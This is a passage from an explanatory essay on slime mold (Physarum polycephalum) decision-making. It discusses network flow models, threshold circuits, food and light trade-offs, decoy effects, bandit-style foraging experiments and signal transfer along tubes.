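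Solé and Pla-Mauri also describe a plasmodium that left one piece of food in two directions. The two branches met and fused into a loop, and then the whole loop withdrew. They explain this withdrawal, which could look like a decision, by the lack of a second piece of food to act as a sink. Without one, no net flow passed through the loop, so its tubes decayed as dead ends do. The equations predict this, but they also predict the loss of every tube whenever there is no second food, which is too strong for an organism whose tubes pump fluid themselves. The loop is therefore consistent with the energy account but is a weak test of it.

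The account is also limited because it starts with a finished network and with food at points that people have chosen, as Öz (2026) notes in *Slime Mold 'Intelligence' Might Just Be Physics After All*, a report on the published version. The account does not explain how a plasmodium explores new ground or finds food, or address learning. Solé and Pla-Mauri conclude that the maze result reflects physics in an artificial setting and "does not reflect an intrinsic cognitive faculty", but whether a physical explanation excludes cognition depends on what cognition requires.

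### Two arms of equal length

When the arms are equally long, F depends only on their total conductivity, so it is the same however that conductivity is divided between them. The final split should therefore depend on how wide the tubes were at the start. Öz describes how researchers could test this by keeping the two routes equally long, varying the starting widths and measuring how the flow ends up divided.

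The experiment could also help to measure μ. If the starting ratio persists, growth is proportional to flow and μ is 1. If a slightly wider tube takes over completely, μ is above 1, and if the tubes even out, it is below 1. Under the version of the levelling-off rule that Meyer and colleagues analysed, a large initial difference leaves one tube, while a small difference leaves two equal tubes.

The energy account's prediction also depends on the questionable assumption that a tube's upkeep is proportional to its conductivity. Doubling a tube's radius would then multiply its upkeep by sixteen, although its volume only quadruples. If upkeep were proportional to volume instead, two tubes would need more upkeep than a single tube with their combined conductivity, about 41 per cent more if the two were equal. An even split would then no longer minimise energy use, and the energy account would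 favour a single tube even with equal arms.

Meyer and colleagues write that experiments and the basic model already show the initially thicker tube winning. They cite Tero and colleagues' 2007 work, but the ring in that experiment had arms of 13 and 42 millimetres, so it doesn't show what happens when the lengths are equal. Meyer and colleagues do suggest a practical way to test this: light thins the tubes it falls on, so experimenters could shine it on one arm to set the starting widths, then switch it off and see which tube wins.

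### A circuit with thresholds

A rival account leaves out the gradual widening of tubes. Proverbio and Giordano (2026), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, model the plasmodium as an electrical circuit in which each segment carries almost no flow until the pressure across it passes a threshold, then opens and lets fluid through easily. The idea has some physical basis, since pressure can break the cell's stiff gel down into fluid and so open a new channel. Earlier experiments also found that the plasmodium often responds to chemicals in a step rather than gradually.

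If each millimetre of tube in the 13- and 42-millimetre ring needs one unit of pressure to open, the short arm opens when the pressure between the foods reaches 13 units. An ideal threshold tube then carries any amount of flow without a further rise in pressure, so the pressure never reaches the 42 units that would open the long arm. Proverbio and Giordano proved that in a larger network the entire flow takes the route with the lowest total of thresholds. This is the shortest route if every millimetre has the same threshold. If light or some other condition raises the threshold in places, the flow may take a longer route.

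They simulated this on a grid with the plasmodium at the top and food along the whole bottom edge. In a uniform environment the flow formed a straight line, and when the thresholds varied at random it formed a single winding path. A less abrupt response left several branches, which may explain the spare tubes that real plasmodia sometimes keep. When flow was proportional to pressure, it spread across the entire grid.

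From this last result, Proverbio and Giordano conclude that a threshold is necessary for an optimal path. That holds for their circuit, whose segments do not grow or shrink with use. In the 2007 model, flow is also proportional to pressure at any moment, but a single path emerges because the tubes change width. Without such changes, 24 per cent of the ring's flow would continue through the long arm indefinitely. A network therefore needs thresholds, reinforcement or both to select a single path, and the final path alone cannot show which the plasmodium uses.

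The equal-arm experiment could also help distinguish the threshold model from reinforcement. The threshold circuit contains no tube widths that depend on past flow. If its segments respond smoothly, it has only one steady state, and two otherwise identical arms should share the flow equally. A lasting effect of the starting widths would support reinforcement. For now, the threshold model makes only qualitative predictions, because its parameters do not correspond exactly to anything biologists can measure in the cell. Like the energy account, it describes only what happens after the plasmodium has finished exploring.

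### Ratios of length

Mori and Koaze (2013), in *Cognition of different length by Physarum polycephalum*, found that how easily the plasmodium tells two routes apart depends more on the ratio of their lengths than on the absolute difference.

This resembles Weber's law in the psychology of perception. A person who can just tell 100 grams from 105 will need a difference of about 50 grams when the weights are around a kilogram. Mori and Koaze suggested that the law does not depend on a nervous system, since an amoeba seems to follow it too.

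The flow equations already give this result. The short arm's share of the flow is

Q_a = (D_a/L_a) / (D_a/L_a + D_b/L_b).

Multiplying both lengths by the same number doesn't change how the flow divides, because the number cancels. A ring with arms of 26 and 84 millimetres sends 76 per cent of its flow down the short arm at the start, exactly as a ring half its size does, with arms of 13 and 42 millimetres. A ring with arms of 100 and 129 millimetres has the same 29-millimetre difference as the smaller ring, but its short arm starts with only 56 per cent of the flow. The growth rule depends on length only through the flow, so two rings with the same proportions and the same starting conductivities go through the same changes at the same speed. The proof contains the constant L_b − L_a, but the lengths also multiply the logarithms on the other side, so dividing everything by L_a leaves only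 the ratio.

The frequency of mistakes should also depend on the ratio of the lengths. When μ is above 1, the longer arm survives if its starting conductivity exceeds the other's by a factor of more than (L_b/L_a)^(μ/(μ−1)). If starting conductivities vary by similar proportions in small and large mazes, the longer route will win equally often in mazes of the same shape. The plasmodium can therefore behave as Weber's law describes even though no part of it senses either length. In the smooth version of the threshold circuit, where flow rises as a power of the pressure, the division of flow between two uniform arms also depends only on the ratio of their lengths, so this result does not favour reinforcement over thresholds.

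The argument for reinforcement relies on the total flow staying the same as the maze gets bigger. Longer tubes resist flow more, and a real plasmodium may not be able to pump as much fluid through them. Under the rule where growth levels off, a weaker total flow leaves fewer routes, so the plasmodium might keep both arms of a small ring but only one arm of a large ring with the same proportions. Running the same maze at several sizes would show where the ratio rule fails.

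## Choosing among foods and escape routes

In the 2023 review, Reid defines a decision as selecting one of several options based on detectable features. This closely follows a definition that Reid and colleagues gave in 2015, which Reid kept because it relies only on what an organism visibly does.

Under this definition, a plasmodium that ends up on one of two foods at random has selected an option but has not made a decision, because nothing it detected determined which food it reached. Experimenters therefore test many plasmodia and look for a consistent preference.

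Reid reports that plasmodia consistently take the better of two options that differ only in food concentration, temperature or light. Taxis is enough to produce most of these choices. The expected outcome is less clear when the richer food is also more brightly lit, because food attracts the cell and light repels it. Reid considers conflicts like this the best test of decision-making, since the organism has to take several features into account at once.

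### Rich food in bright light

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, offered plasmodia two patches of food, one richer than the other. When both patches were in the shade, every plasmodium took the richer one, however small the difference and whether or not the cell was starved. When the richer patch was in the light, the plasmodia took the poorer food in the dark unless the lit patch was much richer. Reid puts the switching point at roughly a fivefold difference in concentration.

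Plasmodia probably don't always require food to be five times as rich before they will accept bright light. Discover describes another experiment by Latty and Beekman, in which plasmodia showed no clear preference between 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent in bright light. The lit food was only 1.7 times as rich, so a cell that always required a fivefold advantage would have chosen the dark option.

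A simple rule can accommodate both results. Suppose that a food of concentration c attracts the cell with strength k ln c, and that light reduces the attraction by a fixed amount ℓ. The cell takes the lit food when

k ln(c_rich) − ℓ > k ln(c_poor),

which is the same as c_rich/c_poor > e^(ℓ/k). A switch at a ratio of five means that ℓ/k is about 1.6, while indifference at 1.7 means that it is about 0.5. Dimmer light, or a cell that responds more strongly to food, would lower the ratio.

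Under this rule, called absolute valuation, each patch gets a score based on its own food and light, and the plasmodium chooses the patch with the higher score. It could plausibly combine the two features because food softens its wall and blue light tightens it. Trade-offs between food and danger, which some researchers also treat as a marker of sentience, therefore show that the cell combines two features of one option. Reid holds that such problems also require the organism to compare options. The light experiments alone do not establish this, but researchers have tested for comparison more directly with decoys and, in *Decision-making without a brain*, with a task modelled on slot machines.

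### Eleven foods at once

A plasmodium can cover several foods at once, which lets it mix its diet. In 2010 Audrey Dussutour's group offered plasmodia 11 foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate, none of which was ideal for the organism. According to Reid, the plasmodia spread over several foods, and the combination came closer to the ideal ratio than any single food would have.

Suppose the ideal is two parts protein to one part carbohydrate, and the only foods available have ratios of 4:1 and 1:1. Five grams of nutrients from the first food supply 4 grams of protein and 1 of carbohydrate. Four grams from the second supply 2 of each. Mixing them gives 6 grams of protein and 3 of carbohydrate, which is the ideal ratio.

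Reid likens the task to the knapsack problem, in which someone must pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The comparison probably makes the task sound harder than it is. The knapsack problem is difficult because each item must be packed whole or left out, whereas a plasmodium can cover a little more of one food and a little less of another.

The cell might arrive at a good mixture in two ways. It could respond to its own state, so that a shortage of protein makes protein-rich food more attractive. Or each food could attract it more strongly the closer the food's ratio is to the ideal. With 11 foods whose ratios fall on both sides of the ideal, the second rule would also produce a roughly balanced diet, even if the cell didn't track what it had eaten. Offering two foods at a time can distinguish these explanations, because a cell that regulates its intake should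 divide itself differently between the foods whenever the ratio of either one changes.

### Fast cells and accurate cells

Reid reports that Latty and Beekman (2011) found a trade-off between speed and accuracy when plasmodia faced difficult choices. In *Phenotypic variability predicts decision accuracy in unicellular organisms*, Dussutour, Ma and Sumpter (2019) examined this trade-off in 2,880 plasmodia from three strains, obtained from Australia, Japan and the United States.

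In the basic test, a plasmodium 1.3 centimetres wide sat 3 centimetres from each of two patches of food. A camera photographed it every five minutes for a day, and the researchers recorded which patch the cell reached first. They tested 60 plasmodia of each strain on every choice. The poor food was 1 per cent oats and the medium food 10 per cent. The rich food also contained egg yolk, which gave it about twice as much protein as the medium food.

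The Japanese strain was the fastest and the least accurate. When one patch was food and the other plain agar, it chose at random unless the food was rich. The Australian strain was the slowest and made the fewest mistakes. The American strain was faster than the Australian one and nearly as accurate, so a faster strain is not always much less accurate. Three strains are too few to establish a general link between speed and accuracy, but within each strain, plasmodia that reached the wrong patch tended to get there sooner than those that reached the right one.

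The explanation seems to lie largely in the time chemicals from the food take to diffuse through the agar. If a plasmodium sets off early, little of the signal has reached it. When Dussutour and colleagues put the food in place 24 hours before the plasmodium, all three strains were about equally accurate, although the Japanese strain was still the fastest. That strain had no trouble detecting the food, but normally left before enough of the signal had arrived. Moving the food to within 1.75 centimetres also reduced errors. Diffusion time increases roughly with the square of distance, so a signal takes almost three times as long to cover 3 centimetres as 1.75. The plasmodium took wrong turns in Adamatzky's maze for a similar reason.

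Dussutour and colleagues suggest that slime molds, like animals, might "ponder difficult decisions longer", but their own experiments support an explanation that relies less on mental processes. A weak food takes longer to produce a detectable gradient in the agar, so part of the delay in a hard choice may occur before the cell has anything to respond to.

Waiting also gives a competitor time to reach the food first. When two plasmodia of different strains shared a dish with one patch of medium food, the Japanese strain reached it first in 83 per cent of trials against the Australian strain and 70 per cent against the American. It often went to the empty patch, but recovered quickly enough to win. When both a medium and a rich food were available, the American strain took over the richer one most often, in 60 per cent of trials against the Australian strain and 63 per cent against the Japanese.

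### Faster when everything is good

Psychologists often explain the timing of choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option over another accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The bigger the difference in value, the faster the evidence tends to build up. If two options are equally good, the decision should be slow, because only noise pushes the total towards either threshold. It should be equally slow whether both options are excellent or both are poor.

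Plasmodia do not behave this way. Dussutour and colleagues gave them two identical foods and found that all three strains reached one of them sooner when both were richer. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* (Marshall, Reina and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to three identical foods, using 50 plasmodia at each of four concentrations: 20, 40, 60 and 80 grams of egg yolk per litre. The plasmodia again arrived sooner when the foods were richer. In a parallel experiment, 117 people had to pick the brightest of three grey patches. When the patches were equally bright, people answered faster if all three were brighter.

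Marshall and colleagues explain why hurrying could be best. A forager that waits may lose its meal to a competitor or die before eating it, so each unit of delay removes a proportion of the expected reward. At a tenth per unit, one unit of delay reduces the reward by 8 when the food is worth 80 and by 2 when it is worth 20. In their simulations of three-way choices, this proportional loss made decisions much faster when all the options were good. A fixed loss per unit of time had little effect.

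This may explain why natural selection would favour the behaviour, but a plasmodium could produce it without weighing what it loses by taking longer. Richer food sends out a stronger signal, and the experiments measured arrival, which includes travel time. If each food independently attracted its own part of the cell, the parts would race, and stronger attraction would make the first arrival earlier. A race would also explain another of Dussutour and colleagues' findings, that plasmodia reached a patch sooner when both patches contained equal foods than when only one contained food.

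Choices between unequal foods are harder to explain. A race between a medium and a rich food should finish sooner than one between a poor and a medium food, but Dussutour and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between these pairs. Accuracy did not differ either, even though the cell lost less by choosing wrongly when the worse food was medium. The researchers call for more replicates and more conditions before settling on a model.

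### When to leave

A foraging organism also has to decide when to stop eating and look elsewhere. In theory, it should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average it could expect from other patches. No plasmodium could know that average. In *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within-patch experience* (2015), Latty and Beekman asked whether the plasmodium uses a rule of thumb instead.

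Researchers placed small pieces of plasmodium in patches of nine food discs arranged in a square. Between three and six of the discs contained 6 per cent oatmeal, and the others contained 1 per cent. Each disc sat on a circle of plastic that stopped its chemicals from spreading through the agar, so the cell had to touch a disc to detect how rich it was. Half the patches were dark and half were lit, since light damages the cell's nuclei and slows its growth. The researchers counted a plasmodium as having left when it extended at least 2 centimetres beyond the nearest food. After they excluded cases of camera failure and fungal contamination, 82 plasmodia remained.

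They estimated how each experience changed the chance that a plasmodium still in the patch would leave in the next short interval. Apart from a small effect of the patch's overall quality, the result amounts to

chance of leaving = baseline × 0.41^R × 0.81^P × 3.33 (if lit),

where R and P are the numbers of rich and poor discs engulfed. A lit plasmodium that has eaten nothing is therefore 3.33 times as likely to leave as a dark one. After one rich disc, its chance of leaving is still 1.4 times the dark baseline, but after two it falls to 0.56 times. Two good meals more than make up for the light.

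Causation could partly run in the other direction, because a plasmodium that stays longer for any reason has time to engulf more discs. But that would not easily explain why rich discs mattered so much more than poor ones, whose effect was only marginally significant. The data also fit a rule based on time since the last meal, which is hard to measure in an organism that can sit on several foods while searching for others.

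Latty and Beekman suggest a mechanism that requires neither memory nor learning. After rich food, plasmodia move more slowly and search a smaller area, so they stay longer. A second slime mold, *Didymium bahiense*, stayed longer after any food, rich or poor, and light made no clear difference to when it left. Yet in a pilot test, all 20 of its plasmodia picked the 6 per cent disc over the 1 per cent one. Evidently, an organism can use a difference in food quality to choose between foods without using it to decide when to leave.

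### Settling on one way out

The food experiments show where a plasmodium goes, but little about how such a spread-out body settles on a single direction. Schick and colleagues (*PRX Life*, 2026) filmed this process in 32 plasmodia trapped by blue light. Each starved cell sat in a dark area of 10 to 30 square millimetres, shaped like a hexagon, square, triangle, star or zigzag diamond. The surrounding light was weak enough for the cell to cross, and there was no food anywhere.

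The plasmodium first filled the dark area. For about an hour and a half, it then pushed small protrusions into the light on all sides and withdrew most of them. These protrusions were usually less than a tenth the size of the body inside the trap. Eventually one grew much larger, advanced more than a millimetre and became the way out. In traps of every shape, the plasmodium escaped near an end of the longest axis.

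Cockerill (2026), in *Physicists Discover How Slime Mold 'Makes Decisions' Without a Brain*, finds it a little odd that the cell would take the longest path rather than the shortest. But the long axis runs through the dark interior, so its length reflects how much body lies behind the escaping front and need not be related to how much light lies ahead. Sharp corners do not explain the preference for the long axis either, because it persisted in nearly circular traps and in the zigzag diamond, where corners of similar sharpness lay on axes of different length.

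The contractions changed along with the protrusions. In one hexagonal trap analysed in detail, the main wave kept switching between the hexagon's long axes. About 20 minutes before the escape, its direction steadied at around 150 degrees, and the plasmodium left at about 160. The researchers also broke the contractions down into component patterns. Several patterns took turns during the probing, and the strongest became dominant around the time of the escape. Schick and colleagues propose that probing helps to select among the patterns, and that the one that transports fluid most efficiently lasts long enough to build a protrusion big enough to carry the body out.

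To identify the most efficient pattern, they calculated the energy that friction uses up in each tube:

Q²/G + (dV/dt)²/(12G).

Here Q is the flow through the tube, V is the tube's volume and G measures how easily fluid moves through it. The first term is the energy used to send fluid along the tube. The second comes from fluid that the tube squeezes back and forth without adding to net transport. In an efficient pattern, most of the energy goes to the first term.

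In the hexagon, the most efficient pattern for a uniform network did not point in the direction the plasmodium escaped. The real network had a large hole, and when the team added the hole to the model, the two best patterns together matched the escape direction. This match is weaker evidence than the escapes themselves, because the researchers adjusted the model to fit a plasmodium they had already watched, and a mixture of two patterns can match many directions.

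A steady wave may drive the escape, but it could also be partly a result of an escape already under way, because the wave tends to follow the body's longest axis and a growing protrusion lengthens the body in its own direction. The hexagon also produced one large protrusion at 90 degrees while the main wave pointed towards 30, so the main wave alone does not determine where the cell pushes outwards. A stronger test would be to impose a wave direction from outside and see whether the plasmodium follows it.

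If the proposed mechanism is right, the body can commit to one direction without any part of it comparing the exits, because the patterns compete through the fluid they all move. However, the exits did not differ in food or in the colour of the light, and the shape of the trap and of the body filling it favoured one exit over another. Schick and colleagues call this a decision because their definition includes internal states. It is doubtful that it meets Reid's definition, because it is unclear whether the plasmodium perceives any difference between the exits.

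The experiment therefore doesn't show how food would affect the plasmodium's escape route. Food beyond one of the trap's nearer sides would soften the wall there and draw fluid towards it, countering the tendency to leave along the long axis. Researchers could raise the food concentration until half the plasmodia left by the nearer side, to measure how much food it takes to offset the long axis's advantage.

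## Does the slime mold compare its options?

Reid points out that when there are only two foods, choosing one is indistinguishable from rejecting the other. A plasmodium that takes the richer food could therefore be valuing each food separately (absolute valuation) or relative to the other (comparative valuation). Experimenters tell these apart by changing the other options available and checking whether the plasmodium's preference between the original two foods changes too.

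### Three tests of independent scoring

Suppose food A attracts the plasmodium with a strength of 6 and food B with a strength of 4, and the chance of taking each food is its strength divided by the total. The plasmodium then takes A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Adding food C, with a strength of 2, raises the total to 12 and changes the shares to 50 per cent for A, 33 for B and 17 for C. The plasmodium takes A and B less often than before, but it still takes A one and a half times as often as B.

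According to what economists call the constant-ratio rule, adding option C should not change the ratio of choices between A and B. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes this rule as a strong version of "independence from irrelevant alternatives", the principle that an inferior third option should not affect the preference between two others. If adding C did change the ratio, the strength of at least one of A and B must have changed.

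That conclusion depends on how strengths turn into choices. Suppose instead that scores can fluctuate and the option with the highest score on each occasion wins. A always scores 5. B scores 10 on 40 per cent of occasions and 1 on the rest, so A again wins 60 per cent of the time. A third option, C, scores 6 on a quarter of occasions and 0 on the rest, independently of B. With C present, A wins only when B and C both score low, which happens 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 per cent of the time. B still wins 40 per cent of the time, and C wins the other 15 per cent. Adding C therefore lowers the ratio of A's wins to B's from 1.5 to about 1.1, although no option's score depends on the other options.

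Regularity is harder to violate because it requires only that adding a new option never raises the share of an old one. If scores fluctuate and the highest score wins, A can beat B and C together only when it would also have beaten B alone, so adding C can lower A's share but never raise it. If A's share does rise when C is added, either the scoring of A or B must have changed, or the choice is not made by picking the highest score.

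The third test, transitivity, presents options only in pairs. A plasmodium passes if it prefers A to B, B to C, and also A to C. One that gives each option a fixed score will always pass, because the scores rank the options. But passing does not rule out comparison, which can also produce a consistent ranking.

### A decoy in the dark

Latty and Beekman applied these tests to the slime mold in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011). According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, they used six options, consisting of three concentrations of oatmeal, each in the light or in the dark. They cut fragments from well-fed and starved plasmodia and gave each fragment a choice of two options. Well-fed fragments chose the richest oatmeal in the dark most often and the poorest oatmeal in the light least often. Starved fragments had similar preferences but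 were more willing to enter the light for rich food. The preferences formed a consistent ranking, so the plasmodia passed the test of transitivity.

Adding a third food changed how the plasmodia chose between the first two. They had divided about evenly between 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent oatmeal in bright light. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, Latty and Beekman then added 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark. Few plasmodia took it, but about 80 per cent now went to the 3 per cent food and around 20 per cent to the 5 per cent food.

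On these figures, the ratio between the two original foods went from 1:1 to 4:1, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. The share of the 3 per cent food also rose from about half to 80 per cent, which breaks regularity. The regularity violation is more telling because neither of the independent scoring schemes described above can produce it. Scientific American reports the effect in the starved plasmodia and says one of the original foods was already more popular, rather than the two being evenly split. In both accounts, the favoured food gained share after the decoy was added.

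The decoy had less oatmeal than the 3 per cent food and was no darker, so it was better in neither respect. It also had less oatmeal than the 5 per cent food, but it had the advantage of being out of the light. This arrangement, in which the decoy is clearly worse than only one of the original options, is usually called *asymmetric dominance*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of a roundworm, notes that researchers have documented its effect in people choosing products, policies and partners.

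Latty and Beekman concluded that the plasmodium uses comparative valuation, and suggested that most organisms that make decisions do the same. Their result is good evidence that the decoy affected the choice between the other two foods, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

### Good reasons to change a preference

A forager may be doing the best it can even when it shows a decoy effect, which economists call irrational. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence from irrelevant alternatives. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the argument's two premises: the options available now indicate what is likely to be available soon, and not all options take the same time to handle.

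An example shows how these premises can produce a reversal. Food A provides 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to eat, while food B provides 6 units and takes 4 minutes. The value of each food is its energy minus what the forager could have gained elsewhere in the time it takes to eat. If the forager could gain 0.5 units a minute elsewhere, A is better, because it is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and B is worth 6 − 2 = 4. Now suppose an inferior third food appears, and that such foods are usually a sign of rich surroundings where the forager could gain 0.8 units a minute. A is then worth 10 − 8 = 2 and B is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, so the forager should switch to B even though it never eats the third food.

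Something similar could apply to the slime mold. A second food in the dark might indicate that shaded food is common nearby, which would make it less worthwhile to risk damage in the light. The shift towards the 3 per cent food would then be sensible rather than a mistake. But the plasmodium would still be treating the lit food differently because of what else was on the plate, so the case for comparison would be about as strong as before.

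Hunger is a more direct challenge to that case. A diner can consistently prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner and coffee to lamb afterwards, because the diner is less hungry by then. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that differences in hunger explained some reported decoy effects in animals. They gave starlings a choice between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Both options gave the same amount of food per second of delay. A third option, the decoy, came in two versions, each giving half as much food per second. Birds trained with one version ate more overall than birds trained with the other.

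The birds' preference for the larger, slower food tended to be stronger when the decoy left them less well fed. When the researchers gave extra food to cancel the difference in intake, the effect of the decoy disappeared. In a separate test without decoys, extra food alone shifted the preference. The decoy experiment had only six birds per group, but together the results suggest that the decoys worked by changing how hungry the birds were.

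Slime molds need no training, so a decoy cannot feed them for days before the test as it did the starlings. But it could feed them during the test, because a plasmodium typically touches all the foods before it settles. Starved plasmodia accept the light more readily than fed ones, so a little food from the decoy would make them more likely to choose the dark food, which is the way they shifted. However, one per cent oatmeal provides little food, and the plasmodium could also be feeding on the two richer foods, so reduced hunger alone is unlikely to explain a change from 50 to 80 per cent. Experimenters could check by giving plasmodia the same small meal before a two-way choice, or by using a decoy that attracts the cell without feeding it.

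### Competition for one body

A decoy can also change a preference through the way a body divides itself among the options. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina, Latty and colleagues, 2011) models groups and organisms in which commitment to an option attracts more commitment. Commitment is the number of ants at a site for an ant colony, and the amount of body and tube connected to a food source for a plasmodium.

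Commitment to each option fades at a constant rate, while a steady supply of new commitment is divided among the options. In the main version of the model, an option attracts new commitment in proportion to (k + x)², where x is its existing commitment and k is a constant. Because of the square, an option that is already ahead gains disproportionately, much as a wide tube does when growth rises faster than flow. Better options also gain faster because of their own quality, but nothing in the model measures the difference in quality between two options.

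Yet the number of options strongly affects how commitment is divided. In one example, 96 per cent of the commitment went to the better of two options. When a second poorer option was added, the best received only 36 per cent and the others 32 per cent each, so the ratio between the best option and a poorer one fell from 24:1 to about 1.1:1. With three options, each received too little commitment at this level of supply for reinforcement to take effect.

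This example breaks the constant-ratio rule, but the best option lost share, whereas the 3 per cent oatmeal gained share in Latty and Beekman's experiment. The model may also be able to produce a gain. When reinforcement is strong, a choice between two options depends heavily on which one gets a head start, and the worse one often wins. A third option dilutes the reinforcement, so the choice depends less on early accidents and more on quality. Nicolis and colleagues note that a supply of commitment that works well for four options can work badly for two. The even split between the 3 and 5 per cent foods might therefore have come from head starts, and the 80:20 split from a slower contest that the dark food usually won. The team did not fit the model to Latty and Beekman's data, so this remains a possibility.

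Nicolis and colleagues think reinforcement is very strong in slime molds and weak in *Temnothorax* ants. These ants lead nestmates to a new nest one at a time, and their preferences stay stable when researchers add options. Reid and Beekman think reinforcement is stronger in ants than in slime molds, but the two views are compatible because the ants in Reid and Beekman's maze laid scent trails, which can build up much faster than a series of guided trips.

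A slime mold's size can also affect whether it concentrates on one food or spreads evenly over two. *Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making* combines a model with experiments on plasmodia of different mass, each offered two identical foods. In the model, a plasmodium above a certain size concentrates on one food, but a very large one spreads evenly over both again.

A second kind of decoy could distinguish this account from comparative valuation. The original decoy was clearly inferior to the 3 per cent food. Experimenters could instead use 4 per cent oatmeal in very bright light, which is clearly inferior to the lit 5 per cent food but has more oatmeal than the 3 per cent food. They would adjust the brightness until plasmodia took the new decoy as rarely as the old one. If plasmodia compare options feature by feature, as people seem to, the new decoy should increase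 the share of the 5 per cent food. In the reinforcement model, only the strength of a decoy's attraction matters, so both decoys should shift the preference in the same direction.

### Two arms with different payoffs

Each food in the decoy experiment had one fixed quality. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid and five co-authors tested whether a plasmodium can choose between two areas when it discovers their quality piece by piece. They adapted the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The gambler can play the machine that has paid best so far or try the other to find out whether it pays more.

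The researchers put a piece of plasmodium between two arms, each 31 millimetres long and made of one-millimetre blocks. Some blocks were plain agar and others contained 5 per cent oats. The first block on each arm always contained oats, so that the plasmodium would start exploring both. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to 48 hours, and the researchers recorded the arm whose far end the plasmodium reached first as its choice. The plasmodium was large enough to cover both arms completely, so its size didn't force it to abandon one.

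In the basic test, one arm had four food blocks and the other had eight, evenly spaced. The vast majority of plasmodia reached the end of the richer arm first. On average, they explored about seven blocks across both arms, then advanced rapidly along the richer one. When the blocks were in random positions, plasmodia explored about 11 and their preference was often slightly weaker. In many of the random layouts, the poorer arm had more food near the start, but plasmodia still tended to choose the richer arm, so they could not have been responding only to the first food they found.

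Doubling the food in both arms, to 8 blocks against 16, had little effect on the preference, while 11 against 16 produced a somewhat weaker one. As with route lengths, the ratio seems to matter more than the absolute difference. In the hardest version, both arms had eight food blocks of varying strength, from 1 to 8 per cent oats, and one arm had twice as much oats in total. Plasmodia chose the richer arm more often than chance in every test with unequal arms, including this one.

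To find out how they did it, the researchers compared the plasmodia's movements with ten possible rules.

| Rule | Where the plasmodium explores next |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | The same direction as last time |
| Anti-autocorrelation | The opposite direction |
| Most successes | The arm with more food finds so far |
| Highest mean | The arm with the higher proportion of food blocks so far |
| Relative successes | Either arm, with chances proportional to the number of finds |
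| Relative means | Either arm, with chances proportional to the proportion of food blocks |
| Most likely | The arm more likely to be the richer one |
| Probability matching | Either arm, with chances equal to its probability of being the richer one |
| Chemotaxis | Towards food in the next block |
| Gittins index | The arm with the best expected return, including the value of exploring it |

The relative successes rule fitted best. It adds one to the number of finds on each arm, so that an arm without any finds still has a chance. A plasmodium that has found six food blocks on the right and three on the left would therefore explore the right arm next with probability

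(6 + 1) / (6 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 7/11,

or about 64 per cent. This stays the same if the six finds came from 12 blocks and the three from only 6. The relative means rule would then give each arm an equal chance, because half the blocks on both sides contained food. The winning rule does not correct for how much of each arm the plasmodium has explored. The chemotaxis rule fitted poorly, which suggests that taxis towards the next piece of food cannot explain the choices.

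According to the paper's abstract, the organism "compares the relative qualities of multiple options". But by the definition used here, the relative successes rule is absolute valuation, because each arm's strength depends only on its own finds. Strengths of 6 and 4 give shares of 60 and 40 per cent, and the total matters only because the plasmodium must go somewhere. If a third arm with one find were added to two arms with strengths of 7 and 4, its strength would be 2 and the ratio between the first two would still be 7:4.

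The rule that best describes the bandit experiment therefore predicts no decoy effect, but Latty and Beekman found a large one. Perhaps the plasmodium handles a trade-off between food and light differently from a simple difference in food, or perhaps the rule describes two arms well but fails with three. A three-armed version of the experiment would show which explanation is right, because the rule predicts that a poor third arm will not affect how the plasmodium divides its exploration between the other two.

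Reid and colleagues point out that the plasmodium can follow the rule through reinforcement in each part of its body, without any overall calculation of which arm is best. If every food block adds the same amount of attraction, and fluid divides in proportion to attraction, the split will be 7:4 without the plasmodium having to calculate the fraction 7/11. It may not even need to remember the food blocks it has found, since it could still be sitting on many of them.

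Under the rule, individual plasmodia should also often drift to one side when both arms are made entirely of food, because each find makes the next move along the same arm more likely. After one find on each arm, a plasmodium has about a 43 per cent chance of eventually making at least 70 per cent of its moves on one arm. The researchers reported that plasmodia explored identical arms equally, but their graphs show the average over many plasmodia, in which those going left and those going right cancel out. Measuring how widely individual plasmodia varied would further test the rule.

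### Signals between the two ends

If a plasmodium compares two foods, something about one food must affect the part of the cell at the other food. Ray, Valentini and colleagues (2019), in *Information Transfer During Food Choice in the Slime Mold Physarum polycephalum*, looked for this effect by cutting tubes 2.5 centimetres long and laying each one between two food blocks. Both blocks contained 10 per cent oats in 54 trials, while in another 42 trials one block contained 10 per cent and the other 2 per cent. A camera recorded each tube every second for about two and three-quarter hours, and software measured its thickness at 50 points.

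The team used a quantity called transfer entropy. For two points X and Y on the tube, it is

T(Y→X) = H(next X | past X) − H(next X | past X, present Y),

where H is uncertainty measured in bits and "next X" is whether the tube at X is about to thicken or thin. Suppose the history of X leaves the two possibilities equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If knowing what Y is doing makes one of them 90 per cent likely, the uncertainty drops to 0.47 bits, so the transfer from Y to X is 0.53 bits. If Y adds nothing to what the history of X already reveals, the transfer is zero.

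With identical foods, the plasmodia had no significant preference, and 23 of the 54 trials ended undecided. The predictive information ran from both ends of the tube towards the middle. With unequal foods, the plasmodia preferred the richer one, and the information ran from the end they rejected to the end they chose, even in trials where they chose the poorer food. There was also about four times as much predictive information as with identical foods (0.21 bits compared with 0.05).

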